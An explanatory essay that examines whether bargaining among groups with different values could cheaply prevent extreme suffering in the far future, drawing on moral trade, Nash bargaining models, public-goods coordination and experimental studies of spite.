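# Would bargaining among diverse values cheaply rule out extreme suffering?

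## What is the argument, and who makes it?

Extreme suffering is suffering so intense that the person or animal experiencing it would give up almost anything to end it. A prisoner being tortured may suffer this way, and so may a gazelle being eaten alive by hyenas. Some philosophers and activists hold that preventing such experiences should come before most other goals, but they are few, and people with other priorities make most decisions. Several writers are nevertheless hopeful, because hardly anyone wants others to be in agony. They argue that those who care most about preventing extreme suffering could offer the rest something in return for avoiding it, and that a small concession should be enough. If they are right, a future in which groups with many different values share power would contain much less extreme suffering than one in which a single faction wins, and perhaps none.

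The worry behind this argument is largely about scale. A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. One example would be people settling thousands of planets and taking factory farming with them. The term concerns the total amount of suffering, not the share of the population that suffers, so a future in which 99 per cent of an astronomically large population lived very well and 1 per cent suffered terribly would still count.

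Not everyone who causes suffering will respond to an offer to stop in the same way. Deliberate suffering is intended, either as an end or as a means. An interrogator who burns a prisoner causes it, whether he enjoys the work or only wants a confession. Incidental suffering is a by-product of pursuing something else, such as the suffering of chickens raised for meat. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill for Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the long-term future, puts the number of chickens slaughtered at about 200 million a day. The people who buy the meat have no interest in the birds' pain, so they would lose nothing if they were offered the same meal without the pain at the same price. An interrogator who enjoys his work would lose that enjoyment if he stopped.

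A suffering-focused moral view gives preventing suffering special priority over creating happiness or other goods. Someone with such a view would end one patient's agony rather than give a thousand contented people an extra holiday. The strictest negative utilitarians think only suffering counts. Others think happiness also counts but can never outweigh the worst suffering, or that enough happiness can outweigh it but suffering weighs more. Most people with suffering-focused views also care about other things, such as justice or autonomy.

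### Trade between moral views

The philosopher Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, gives the standard account of how people with conflicting moral views can trade with each other. In his first example, Victoria is a vegetarian because animals suffer in the meat industry. Her friend Paul gives 10 per cent of his income to fight global poverty. He eats meat because it is slightly more convenient, and does not think that animals matter morally. Each is frustrated by the other's indifference, so they agree that Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty if Paul becomes a vegetarian. Either can end the arrangement at any time, and because they trust each other, they check on each other's progress only once a year.

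Victoria used to give about $100 a year to such charities and would not have given 1 per cent for the sake of the poor alone. Paul would not have given up meat for the sake of animals. Yet both think the world is better for their agreement. Several hundred dollars a year now go to the cause Paul cares about, with only a small inconvenience to him, and Victoria has roughly doubled her effect on animal suffering at modest expense.

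Moral trade, in its usual sense, is an exchange between parties with different moral views that each party thinks makes the world better. Ord's formal definition is wider and includes any trade made possible by differences in moral views. For example, it includes a trade in which Victoria pays a stranger to stop eating meat. Ord calls this trade mixed because she gains morally and he gains financially. Most of the deals that matter for extreme suffering would be mixed, because one side cares about the victims and the other accepts a side payment, which is something of value given in return for a concession on another matter.

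People with directly opposed views can still trade if they agree about something else. In Ord's second example, two colleagues, Rebecca and Christopher, plan to give $1,000 each to opposite sides of a fight over gun control. They agree to send the $2,000 to Oxfam instead, which they both support. The deal can work even if they disagree a fair amount about the facts. If each thinks campaigners on their own side are twice as effective as their opponents, each will expect the two opposing gifts to have the same net effect as a $500 gift to their own side. Each should still accept the deal if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

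The disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they strike no bargain, limits what such deals can achieve. Either party will reject an option it ranks below that point, however good the option looks to the other side or to a neutral observer. A party that already gets nearly everything it wants without a deal has little reason to concede much. The outcome also depends on who takes part. The animals have no part in the deal between Victoria and Paul, and they gain from it only because Victoria cares about them. For most of his essay, Ord judges a trade solely by the views of the people who make it and sets aside its effects on outsiders.

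### Buying less suffering

Brian Tomasik, a writer whose main concern is to reduce suffering, applied the idea this way two years before Ord's essay appeared. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines factions with different values competing for control of the far future in a race to build the first artificial general intelligence. They may disagree, for example, about what he calls suffering subroutines, pieces of software that feel pain while they do useful work. Many factions would like to run them, but negative utilitarians would like to stop them.

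Tomasik treats this pain like pollution and borrows a remedy from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and the people downwind can often settle their dispute by bargaining. The negative utilitarians could give the others stars and planets if they agreed to use painless algorithms, "even if they're slightly costlier". The negative utilitarians might have won those stars and planets had everyone gone on fighting, but they can spare them because they aren't trying to fill the cosmos with anything in particular.

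Tomasik says that his essay draws heavily on Carl Shulman's ideas. He also quotes a 2008 suggestion by Toby Ord that charities on opposite sides of the gun and abortion debates should redirect the parts of their budgets that offset each other to a cause both sides support. By the time he last revised the essay, in 2018, Tomasik ranked compromise among the most important projects for people who want to reduce suffering.

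Tobias Baumann applied this idea to a dispute among longtermists, people who give great weight to how their actions affect the far future. They had disagreed about whether preventing human extinction is worth much if the future may contain astronomical amounts of suffering. In *Common ground for longtermists*, Baumann (2020) replies that both camps should want competing powers to compromise, because large conflicts make both extinction and suffering on that scale more likely. He adds that with better technology, compromise can satisfy everyone. For example, cultured meat would spare animals and let people eat as they do now. But the common ground he describes includes concern for all sentient beings and for future generations, and he concedes that such views are uncommon in wider society. Agreement among longtermists is therefore weak evidence about a bargain that has to include everyone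 else.

In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask instead how humanity might reach a future nearly as good as it could be. They doubt that most people will converge on the correct morality, and they think the most likely route is trade among people who only partly agree. They also briefly make the argument about suffering. Even if most people care little about the welfare of digital beings, a minority that does care could bargain for a considerable improvement, provided it takes few enough resources.

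### The argument in steps

These writings contain the parts of a single argument. "Value system" here means whatever a person or group ultimately wants, moral or not.

1. Few value systems include a wish for extreme suffering.
2. Avoiding extreme suffering costs the holders of other value systems little.
3. Some parties care a great deal about avoiding it, and have something to offer in return.
4. The parties can strike a bargain and keep it.
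5. Therefore a compromise among many value systems would exclude extreme suffering.

The argument relies on the premise that few people want extreme suffering. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), a talk to an audience interested in doing the most good they can, the speaker said that all plausible value systems agree that suffering is undesirable, other things being equal. But a bargain over the future has to include whoever holds power, even if their values are not ones a philosopher would call plausible. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* describes two exceptions to the premise. Sadists may enjoy inflicting pain for its own sake, and fanatics may believe it morally good to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers, a class that can include most of humanity. A commenter under *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* distinguishes fanatics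 from mere conquerors, who want power but have no motive of their own for tormenting anyone, and so should in principle be open to moral trade. Other counterexamples are people who would give something up to see an enemy hurt and people who think that the guilty deserve agony. People who chiefly want to be better off than their neighbours are also a problem for the premise, since another person's loss can serve them as well as their own gain.

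The claim that other values would have to sacrifice little to prevent extreme suffering has the least evidence behind it. Tomasik assumes that painless algorithms would need only slightly more resources, and Forethought makes a small sacrifice a condition of the argument without estimating its size. The sacrifice also depends on how the suffering is prevented. Almost everyone would accept removing only the misery from an otherwise happy civilisation, but almost no one except people with the strictest suffering-focused views would accept preventing the whole civilisation. So the claim is credible only for targeted remedies. Even then it fails where cruelty is useful, because a regime that tortures people to keep others obedient would lose a means of control if it stopped. A concession that looks small to an outsider may also feel like a defeat to the party making it.

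Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes preventing intense suffering as the top priority of several plausible moral views and a fairly high one for many others. But caring about suffering does not by itself give a party bargaining power. In Tomasik's scheme, a faction's weight in the compromise depends on its chance of winning if the fight went on, and hence on its money, political influence and technology. He admits that this amounts to "might makes right". Forethought warns that if only a few people end up with power, there may be no one among them who represents the correct moral views. The beings most at risk, such as animals and digital minds, cannot bargain, so they rely on a proxy to do it for them. Strong concern can also backfire, because the more visibly a party cares about suffering, the more others stand to gain by threatening to cause it. Forethought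 thinks that such threats could destroy most of the value of a future built on trade.

If the gains from bargaining are so large, why don't people already trade in this way? Ord remarks that there is strikingly little moral trade in the world and almost nothing set up to arrange it. Tomasik had never heard of two opposed charities agreeing to cancel their campaigns, and he guesses at several reasons. Each side may overrate its own effectiveness, or may be unwilling to admit that the other side gets more done per dollar. Some donors may give to show where they stand and care less about changing the law. Some people also refuse on principle to exchange certain things for anything.

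Parties who agree to a bargain must also keep it. Contracts in peaceful countries rely on legal enforcement, and Tomasik sees nothing comparable in the "wild west" of AI development, especially once one faction has won and no longer needs anyone's consent. Forethought is more hopeful because it thinks superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable. Both positions are conjectures. Legal bans on torture are closer to a real test of the argument, because states with little else in common have promised not to inflict one form of extreme suffering.

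### Lowering the risk and ruling it out

Even if the premises are mostly true, the conclusion can be read in two ways. The weaker reading is that compromise makes extreme suffering rarer or less probable than it would be if the factions fought for sole control. The stronger reading is that compromise rules it out. The difference might not matter much in a small world, but it would in a very large one. If a civilisation would contain a million times today's amount of extreme suffering without any bargain, and bargaining removed 99 per cent of it, that would be an enormous success, but ten thousand times today's amount would remain.

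Tomasik, Baumann, and Moorhouse and MacAskill all make claims of the weaker kind, and none makes the stronger one. Forethought writes of considerably improving the welfare of digital beings, and Baumann of opportunities from which all sides gain. Tomasik's sample compromises deliberately leave some suffering in place. In one, animal advocates and defenders of wild nature agree to spare part of the wildlife that suffers. In another, a robotics company trains its machines with an algorithm that is extremely effective but painful to them. After a long fight in the legislature, the company may use it only where it can show an ethics committee a clear need. Painful training falls substantially but does not stop, and the remaining cases are those where the company would have lost the most by stopping. Avoiding suffering may therefore require little sacrifice on average but a large one in the last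 cases.

The other obstacle to the stronger claim is that a compromise gives every party with any power some of what it wants, no matter what that is. Tomasik imagines a farmer called Joe, who believes that African Americans deserve to be slaves and does not want anyone to change his mind. Tomasik thinks a compromise weighted by power would be more than 99 per cent against slavery, because Joe's side has so little power left. To reach 100 per cent, the others would have to buy Joe out. Tomasik thinks this could be cheap. Joe's prospects are so poor that a couple of extra shirts might persuade him to let the others change his mind.

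Joe sells because he is weak and wants shirts. Someone who commanded a tenth of the world's resources, and who valued his enemies' suffering above anything the others could offer, would have neither reason to sell. Including more bargainers makes it more likely that one of them will give up resources to prevent extreme suffering, but also more likely that one of them will be someone like this. If such a person is included, the stronger claim fails, though the weaker claim can still hold as long as his share is small.

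## How would the bargain work, and what would it cost?

Tomasik gives a numerical example for one of his sample compromises, which concerns wild animals. Deep ecologists want to preserve ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if that means eliminating most wild habitats. Whichever side wins the race to build artificial general intelligence can impose its values on the whole future. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0. Because they have equal resources, each has an even chance of winning, so the expected value of the race is 50 for each side.

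The welfarists could instead propose to remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They would keep some of every species and add lifelike robots and painless simulations. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists would find this about 60 per cent as good as victory. Each side would then be certain of getting 60 per cent of the value of victory, instead of taking a gamble worth 50 per cent.

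Not every conflict allows a settlement like this. We can plot all possible outcomes on a graph, with the welfarists' score along the bottom and the ecologists' score up the side. The outer edge of these outcomes is the frontier, where neither side can gain unless the other loses. If the two sides wanted exact opposites, the frontier would be a straight line and their scores would always add up to 100. A settlement that gave one side 60 would give the other 40, and the side with 40 would do better to fight. Both sides can get 60 only if the frontier curves outward.

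It curves outward here because the ecologists care about some animals much more than others. For illustration, Tomasik sets the ecologists' score at 100 − w²/100, where w is the welfarists' score. The welfarists' first 10 points then lower the ecologists' score by only 1 point, while their last 10 lower it by 19. A settlement worth 60 to the welfarists could be worth as much as 64 to the ecologists.

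The two sides must also roughly agree about who would win. If each believed it had a 70 per cent chance of winning, each would demand at least 70, and no point on the curve gives both sides that much. If both sides are equally overconfident, no deal is possible once each puts its own chance of winning above about 62 per cent.

Tomasik describes a case in which compromise gains nothing. One party wants only paperclips and the other only staples, and each values half the universe as much as a 50% chance of getting all of it. Splitting the universe is then no better for either party than fighting over it at even odds, if fighting wastes nothing. But if someone designs a staple with room for a paperclip inside, the staple party can offer to include paperclips in return for a larger share. Similar values can be harder to combine than very different ones. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought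 gives the example of two believers who each want worship devoted to their own god. Either believer could probably gain more by trading with an environmentalist than with the other believer.

### What the buyer pays

Like the staple with room for a paperclip, a painless method gives both sides something they want, because the user still gets the product and the person who cares about suffering gets rid of the pain. Tomasik does not say how many stars and planets suffering reducers would have to give up in exchange for such methods.

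*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gives the standard way to calculate the terms of a bargain. Two people can both gain by cooperating, but they have to agree on how to share the gain. Nash measures each person's gain over the disagreement point, which is what they get if they fail to agree, and sets conditions for a reasonable bargain. The two should not pass up an outcome that is better for both. If their positions are identical, they should gain equally. If they would choose a certain bargain from a long list, they should choose the same one from any shorter list that still contains it. The result should also not depend on the units in which each person's satisfaction is measured. The only rule that meets these conditions, known as the Nash bargaining solution, is to choose the outcome with the largest product of the two gains.

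In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his. The product of their gains is 60, and no other swap gives a higher product. The calculation is easier when people can pay in money and value it in proportion to the amount, because each then makes the same profit.

Suppose the world contains 100 units of resources. A majority holds 90 and uses a painful process that it could replace with a painless one at a cost of 1.8. A minority holds the other 10 and would pay up to 8 to end the pain. Any price between 1.8 and 8 leaves both better off, and their combined gain is 6.2. Nash's solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, so each gains 3.1 and the price is 4.9. The product is then 9.61. At a price of 2, the majority would gain 0.2 and the minority 6, for a product of only 1.2.

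The change uses less than 2 per cent of the world's resources, but the minority has to hand over 49 per cent of its own, and the majority keeps the difference. Preventing extreme suffering may therefore take little from other value systems even though the people who want to prevent it have to give up a great deal.

Even if better technology made the painless method free, the minority would still pay 4. A minority that cares more would pay more for the same change. One willing to pay all 10 of its units would pay 5.9, while one willing to pay only 3 would pay 2.4. The price would fall if the majority cared a little too. If it valued an end to the pain at 1, it would need only 0.8 in compensation, and the price would be 4.4. Competition among sellers would not necessarily lower the price, because a buyer who wants every farm to change can't switch to another seller.

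Even if suffering reducers can spare these resources, they may need them for later bargains. Suppose the minority, now left with 5.1 units, would give them all to end a second source of suffering that also costs 1.8 to replace. The price would be 3.45, and the remaining 1.65 would not cover even the cost of replacing a third source. If the minority had needed to cover only replacement costs, its original 10 units would have paid for five replacements.

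These prices depend on Nash's assumptions that both parties are highly rational, bargain equally well and know exactly what the other wants. A minority that could hide how much it cared might pay closer to 1.8, but a majority that had to guess might ask for too much and get nothing. Nash also assumes that neither party can harm the other without its consent, which excludes threats to worsen the disagreement point. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different rule from different conditions. Their rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. In this example, it also gives a price of 4.9.

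### The last one per cent

So far the painless method has had the same cost in every use, but a painful process will be much harder to replace in some uses than in others. Suppose an economy spends 100 units on such a process, spread evenly over all its uses.

| Share of uses | Extra cost of going painless | Added to the total bill |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 0.9 |
| 9% | 10% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 500% | 5.0 |

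Replacing the first 99 per cent of uses costs 1.8, and replacing the last 1 per cent costs 5, nearly three times as much. A buyer who would pay up to 0.2 for each percentage point would buy the first 90 points at 0.01 each and the next nine at 0.1 each, but not the last.

The same buyer could afford a complete ban, since they would pay up to 20 to end all the uses and replacing them all costs only 6.8. But if the two sides are free to negotiate, both will prefer a deal that leaves out the last 1 per cent. The buyer loses something worth 0.2 to them, and the economy saves 5, some of which it can pass on as a lower price. The painful uses that remain therefore result from successful bargaining. Only a buyer who cared about the last uses at least 25 times as much would want to include them.

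One per cent of the uses may also account for more than 1 per cent of the suffering. If the 1 per cent that were hardest to replace were ten times as painful as the rest, about 9 per cent of the original suffering would remain.

People can also stop using the process without replacing it. If a use takes 1 unit of resources and produces a benefit worth 1.5 units, giving it up loses only 0.5, however many resources the painless version would need. The suffering most likely to remain after a bargain therefore comes from uses that are both hard to replace and very valuable to someone.

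No one knows how much suffering a compromise would prevent overall. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* (2014) gives a deliberately low figure. In its example, two superpowers have equal chances of controlling the future, and one would allow 2 per cent more suffering than the other. The paper assumes that a compromise would bring suffering about 0.1 per cent below the average of the two outcomes. A compromise between parties with such similar attitudes to suffering can't change much, because even if the more humane superpower got its way completely, suffering would be only about 1 per cent below the average.

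### Many people who each care a little

In these examples the minority acts as one buyer, but concern about suffering may be spread thinly over many people. Suppose 100 people would each pay up to 0.1 units to end the pain. Together they would pay up to 10, far more than the 1.8 it costs, and an equal share would be 0.018 each. But none of them would pay the 1.8 alone. Each benefits from the end of the pain whether or not they contribute, so each has a reason to free ride by leaving the others to pay.

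In *Moral public goods*, Paul Christiano describes a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns 10,000 times as much as a peasant, and cares about himself as much as about all the peasants together. A coin is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but a noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself, so he values giving away a coin only a hundredth as much as keeping it. But if every noble gives a coin, the peasants get a thousand coins, which each noble values ten times as much as the one he gave up. So no noble will donate alone, but all of them should welcome a tax on nobles that goes to the peasants.

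Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) applies this idea to the far future. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. In one example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill theirs with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, perhaps flourishing civilisations. Each values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good. Without an agreement, they all make simulations. If they all agree to make the shared good, each gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of the shared good, which is a thousand times better by their own standards.

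A more detailed model has 10 billion people, $100 trillion and an even stronger five-billion-to-one preference for simulations. A single ruler with all the money would spend nothing on the shared good, and nor would 10 billion people acting separately. If those people coordinated, they would spend $99 trillion on it. By this reasoning, very weak concern about extreme suffering could be enough to rule it out if almost everyone had that concern and could be made to pay.

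Voluntary contracts are a poor way to collect the money. Forethought examines assurance contracts, in which people promise to pay only if enough others sign. Suppose 1,000 people can each promise $1, and the contract takes effect if 900 sign. Each person values a dollar spent on the shared good at one cent. If the contract succeeds, everyone gets a benefit worth $9 to them, whether or not they signed, but only those who signed pay the dollar. Signing is therefore worthwhile only if your signature is likely enough to decide whether the contract takes effect. In the equilibrium Forethought calculates, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5 per cent, and the contract succeeds about a third of the time.

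Larger groups are more likely to succeed if the good is valuable enough to them. With 100 million people who value a dollar of shared spending at a tenth of a cent, the contract succeeds 99 per cent of the time. At a thousandth of a cent, the chance falls to 0.001 per cent, even though everyone would get a benefit worth $900 for a dollar. Requiring every person to sign would remove the temptation to free ride, but then a single refusal would void the contract.

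This weakens the hope that advanced AI will make bargaining easy by making contracts unbreakable, because an unbreakable contract binds only those who sign it. Forethought suggests that people might alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute to it. The calculations cover contracts that people sign once, all at the same time, and Forethought has looked less closely at arrangements with several rounds. It currently favours governments that can tax.

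Taxation works best for causes that most people support slightly. If one voter in ten cares intensely about extreme suffering and the rest don't care at all, the minority will still have to offer the majority something in return for its agreement. People who share several goals may also prefer to fund a narrower one. In Forethought's example, a nationalist values benefits to his nation a hundred times as much as something the whole world values. He does better by funding national benefits with a billion fellow nationalists than by funding the global goal with all 10 billion people. A world that was good at funding shared goals might therefore spend its money on national glory, or on something worse, before it spent any on preventing agony.

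Spreading power more widely does not always help. Suppose everyone wants one unit of resources for themselves before they will spend anything on a shared good. A ruler with 100 units would spend 99 on the shared good, while 50 people with two units each would spend only 50 in total. Many people today also seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, however much good the money does, so coordination would make their donations more effective but not larger.

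A commenter on *Moral public goods* doubts that donors to global poverty charities care about ending poverty. If they did, the commenter argues, they would try harder to organise joint funding, so they probably give in order to feel or appear good. Donors with that motive would give up little for a bargain that ended suffering but gave them no credit. But free riding would also explain the lack of joint funding, even if donors do care about ending poverty.

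Forethought also discusses a more speculative solution, called evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe is vast enough, it may contain huge numbers of beings who reason as we do but whom we can never contact. On this view, a person's choice to fund a widely shared good or to free ride is evidence that those beings will choose the same way, so nobody can expect to free ride while others like them contribute. But this works only for people who accept an unusual theory of rational choice and believe that distant strangers' decisions are linked to theirs.

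### Power and gambling

The two sides in Tomasik's first example were equally strong, but he also works through a case in which the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning and the welfarists have 20 per cent. The Nash solution then gives the ecologists about 88 points and the welfarists about 34. The welfarists gain 14 points from the deal and the ecologists gain 8, but the welfarists would have ended up with about 61 if the odds had been equal. A bargain improves on what each party could expect without it, but a party that could expect little will usually still end up with little. Sufferers who have no power do not get even that unless someone bargains for them.

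*Gains from trade: Slug versus Galaxy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an extreme example in which a republic that spans a galaxy negotiates with a slug that may own one leaf. A rule that gave their preferences equal weight would devote much of the galaxy's production to the slug, and the republic would never agree. The post criticises Nash's solution for having no concept of relative power. Power plays no part in the multiplication, but it does affect the disagreement point, because the republic already has the galaxy and will reject any deal that leaves it worse off.

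The post proposes weighting each party's preferences by how much that party would gain from controlling the other's decisions. This can be much harsher on the weaker party. A commenter points out that if two parties each value resources in proportion to the amount, and one owns slightly more, the rule gives everything to the richer one.

The parties' power changes over time, so the timing of their deal matters. Tomasik compares a growing moral movement to a start-up deciding whether to sell now or wait. He expects concern for wild animals to grow, so he would not accept a small concession today. But waiting can also go wrong, as it did for Groupon, which turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives a reason to bargain early. People may be easy to satisfy while they still lack things they need, but once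 they are very rich, satisfying their remaining wants may take ever more resources.

Most of these examples assume that parties are willing to divide things. Many people should be, because a modest share of the universe would give them most of what they want. Tomasik mentions people who just want one immortal copy of themselves. They should readily trade a small chance of controlling everything for a guarantee of that copy, much as people buy insurance.

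A party with increasing returns, by contrast, would rather gamble for all the resources than share them, because each additional unit is worth more to it than the last. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of all matter would give this person a quarter of the maximum value, while a 50% chance of getting all of it would be worth half the maximum in expectation. Tomasik thinks such parties are rare.

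Nash's theory allows the parties to draw lots instead of dividing the goods. That would avoid the damage of a war, but the winner would still get everything. For preventing extreme suffering, a lottery is a poor substitute for compromise, because the draw itself doesn't stop the winner from using painful methods. The parties could agree beforehand that the winner would avoid such methods, but the loser would have no power left to enforce the agreement.

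### Keeping the promise

The minority that pays 4.9 units to end a painful process faces a similar difficulty. It pays once for the majority to keep using the painless method, but after being paid, the majority can save money by switching back. The minority could protect itself by paying in instalments and stopping if the pain resumed.

Tomasik recommends much the same approach wherever parties deal with each other repeatedly. Suffering reducers should cooperate first, and temporarily withdraw their help from anyone who does not return it. He relies on tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which such strategies did well without any authority to enforce agreements. The players faced the same choice repeatedly, and although each could gain by cheating in any one round, both did better by continuing to cooperate. Tomasik accepts that the final race to build artificial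 general intelligence would be different, because the loser might never get another turn.

The buyer also has to know whether the seller is keeping the agreement. A painful program and a painless one might produce identical results, so someone would have to inspect the program itself and know which kinds of computation involve suffering. Exceptions make this harder, because an inspector who finds a painful program must then work out whether it is permitted. A complete ban would require the seller to give up more, but it would be simpler to police.

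Tomasik considers how enforcement might work across the Virgo Supercluster, a region 110 million light years wide that contains our galaxy. If representatives met at its centre, a message from the most distant parts would take 55 million years to arrive, and a reply would take just as long. Local rulers could destroy any inspectors sent to check on them. He thinks a balance of factions in every galaxy would be safer, because each could watch the others. Alternatively, the factions could agree on a compromise before anyone left and send the same mixture of projects everywhere. Even that might not last, because the artificial minds carrying it out would have to keep the same goals for billions of years, which Tomasik thinks would be very hard.

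## Will people pay to make others suffer?

The case for a cheap bargain assumes that few people want others to suffer. If many do, the rest will have to buy them off, and the cost will depend on how badly they want it. Economists have tested the assumption by giving people a chance to harm a stranger without gaining anything themselves. The harm is usually a small loss of money, because researchers can't ethically let volunteers inflict anything like extreme suffering. Spite here means being willing to give something up to make someone else worse off.

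Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, recruited 116 people at Warwick University, most of them students. They played in groups of four, with screens between them, and first built up money by betting. Two players in each group got larger stakes and then a further gift, only because their surnames came first in the alphabet. These players ended up with about £11 each on average, and the others with about £6. Each player could then pay to destroy the others' money, at a price of 2, 5, 10 or 25 pence per pound, depending on the session. Nobody could keep the money they destroyed.

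Some 62.5 per cent of the players burned other players' money, though Zizzo and Oswald had expected a price of 25 pence to put most people off. The average player lost nearly half their money. Much of this looks like envy or a sense of injustice. Players who had missed out on the gifts targeted gift money more than money won by betting. Some of the players who had received gifts seem to have burned others' money because they expected the others to burn theirs. One explained afterwards, "I fried them first". Neither motive is a wish for suffering as such. Someone who burns an undeserved gift objects to how the experimenters shared out the money, and might stop if the shares were fairer.

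*The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (Abbink and Sadrieh, 2008) introduced the joy-of-destruction game to test whether people would cause harm even when nothing was unfair. Forty students at Tilburg University earned money by evaluating magazine advertisements. Each had an anonymous partner, and after every round each could destroy up to 80 cents of the other's earnings. Students neither paid nor earned anything by destroying money. In an open version, the victim could see what the partner had done. In a hidden version, a random draw also destroyed some of the money, so the victim usually couldn't tell how much the partner had destroyed. The students destroyed money in 8.5 per cent of decisions in the open version and 39.4 per cent in the hidden one. Those who had earned little destroyed no more than the rest, so envy is an unlikely explanation.

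In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (2009), Abbink and Herrmann charged people for destroying money and let each pair play only once. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026), a review of these games, reports the results that Abbink and Herrmann published in 2011. Destroyers paid one unit for every five they destroyed, and 25.8 per cent of people destroyed money in the hidden version, compared with 10 per cent in the open one.

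Students are not unusual in paying to harm others. Jeon and Mago also describe an experiment by Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2014) with herders in southern Namibia, 32 per cent of whom paid to reduce another herder's income. The share was 40 per cent where the land yielded little and 23 per cent where it yielded more, although the two areas had similar politics and culture.

Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, pooled 95 studies from 38 countries, with 24,086 participants. People harmed someone 29 per cent of the time when they had the chance, and destroyed about a fifth of what they could have destroyed. Published studies did not find more harm than unpublished ones, so selective publication doesn't explain the result. But the average covers people with very different motives, including envy, revenge and fear, and only some of them would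 want payment for leaving others alone.

### Fear of being harmed first

In most of these games both players choose at the same time, so a player may destroy a partner's money only because they expect the partner to destroy theirs. Jeon and Mago describe two experiments that tested this directly. In one, by Abbink and de Haan (2014), pairs of players built up earnings over several rounds, and at any point a player could pay to "deactivate" the other, which wiped out the other's earnings and prevented retaliation. The rate of destruction reached 77.8 per cent when both players had this power, but nobody used it when only one player had it.

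Simunovic and colleagues (2013) found much the same in a single-round game. About half the participants attacked when either side could, but only 4 per cent did when the other side could not attack. When players could buy a defence, most of those who would otherwise have attacked bought it instead, so protection was enough to make them leave others alone without a bribe.

Fear also accounts for much of the harm in the joy-of-destruction games. In Abbink and Herrmann's hidden version, 56 per cent of the people who destroyed money expected their partner to do the same. About 11 per cent of all players destroyed money without expecting their partner to destroy theirs. Among the Namibian herders who did not expect an attack, 22 per cent in the poorer area and 7 per cent in the richer one still destroyed money. However, expectations are imperfect evidence of motive, because someone who wants to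 hurt a partner may excuse it by assuming the partner will do the same.

In *Nastiness in Groups*, Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues (2024) controlled for what people expected a stranger to do. They gave 795 Slovak university students €10 each and let them pay 50 cents to destroy €5 of a stranger's money. Each student made three choices: one without knowing what the stranger had done, one in case the stranger had destroyed some of the student's money, and one in case the stranger had left it alone. Among students who decided on their own, only 4 per cent would harm a stranger who had left their money alone. The average across all three choices was 20 per cent, so the other two must have averaged about 28 per cent. A standard game that did not separate these cases would have made the students look several times as spiteful.

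Players have done more harm in other one-sided games. Kessler and colleagues (2012), as cited in Jeon and Mago's review, report that 15.5 per cent of players destroyed money when the victim could do nothing to them. Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) found a rate of about 11 per cent in an online experiment with more than 400 Americans, where harming others was free. Some of these people may have been bored. Müller and colleagues (2022) found that destruction fell when players had something else to do, though other researchers have tried to allow for boredom and still found some spite.

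### Sharing the blame

The hidden versions of these games suggest that people behave worse when nobody can trace the harm to them, but more secrecy does not always lead to more harm. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment by Vorlaufer (2019) with 480 people in rural Namibia. When participants had to tell the experimenter in person what they had chosen, 15.8 per cent destroyed money. When their choices were hidden only from the other participants, 29.8 per cent did. When the experimenter couldn't identify them either, the rate was 19.4 per cent.

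Shared responsibility had a clearer effect in Bauer and colleagues' experiment. Some of the Slovak students belonged to groups of three strangers, and a random draw picked one member's choice to count for the whole group. Nobody learned whose choice it was. In these groups, 13 per cent harmed a stranger who had left them alone, compared with 4 per cent of those who decided individually. When the members sat together and could see each other's choices, the figure was 7 per cent. When they had to discuss the choice and make a joint decision, it was 2 per cent.

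The effect of cover also appeared in a nationally representative sample of 4,243 Slovak adults. In a further experiment with 3,349 adults, adding an option to be kind made harm less common overall, though cover still increased it. Bauer and colleagues therefore warn that standard games may exaggerate how many people want to harm others, because harm is the only thing a player can do to someone else in them.

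The share of spiteful people in a population therefore doesn't determine how spiteful its decisions are. Negotiators who have to defend their demands to each other resemble the students who talked. Officials who are each responsible for a small part of a large organisation's cruel policy are more like the students whose individual choices were hidden in a group.

### What happens when harming costs more

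In a bargain, anyone who insists on cruelty gives up whatever the others were offering. If people's desire to harm others falls steeply as they have to give up more for it, modest offers should persuade most of them to stop.

In Zizzo and Oswald's experiment, the price had no detectable effect on whether people burned money, but it did affect how much they burned. Players burned an average of about £5.60 at prices of up to 10 pence in the pound, and about £3.15 at 25 pence. The amount burned fell by a smaller proportion than the price rose, so players spent more on burning in total. At the highest price, they gave up almost 15 per cent of their own earnings.

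These players still had to guess what everyone else would do. In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo reduced this problem by carrying out the decisions of only one player, picked at random after everyone had chosen. Almost half still burned money, and they eliminated about 23 per cent of the others' earnings. Up to a price of about 0.22 for each unit destroyed, a 10 per cent rise in price reduced the amount burned by less than 10 per cent. According to Jeon and Mago, people burned less under this design than in the original game and responded more to the price. Some of the apparent indifference to price in the original game may therefore have come from fear of what others would do.

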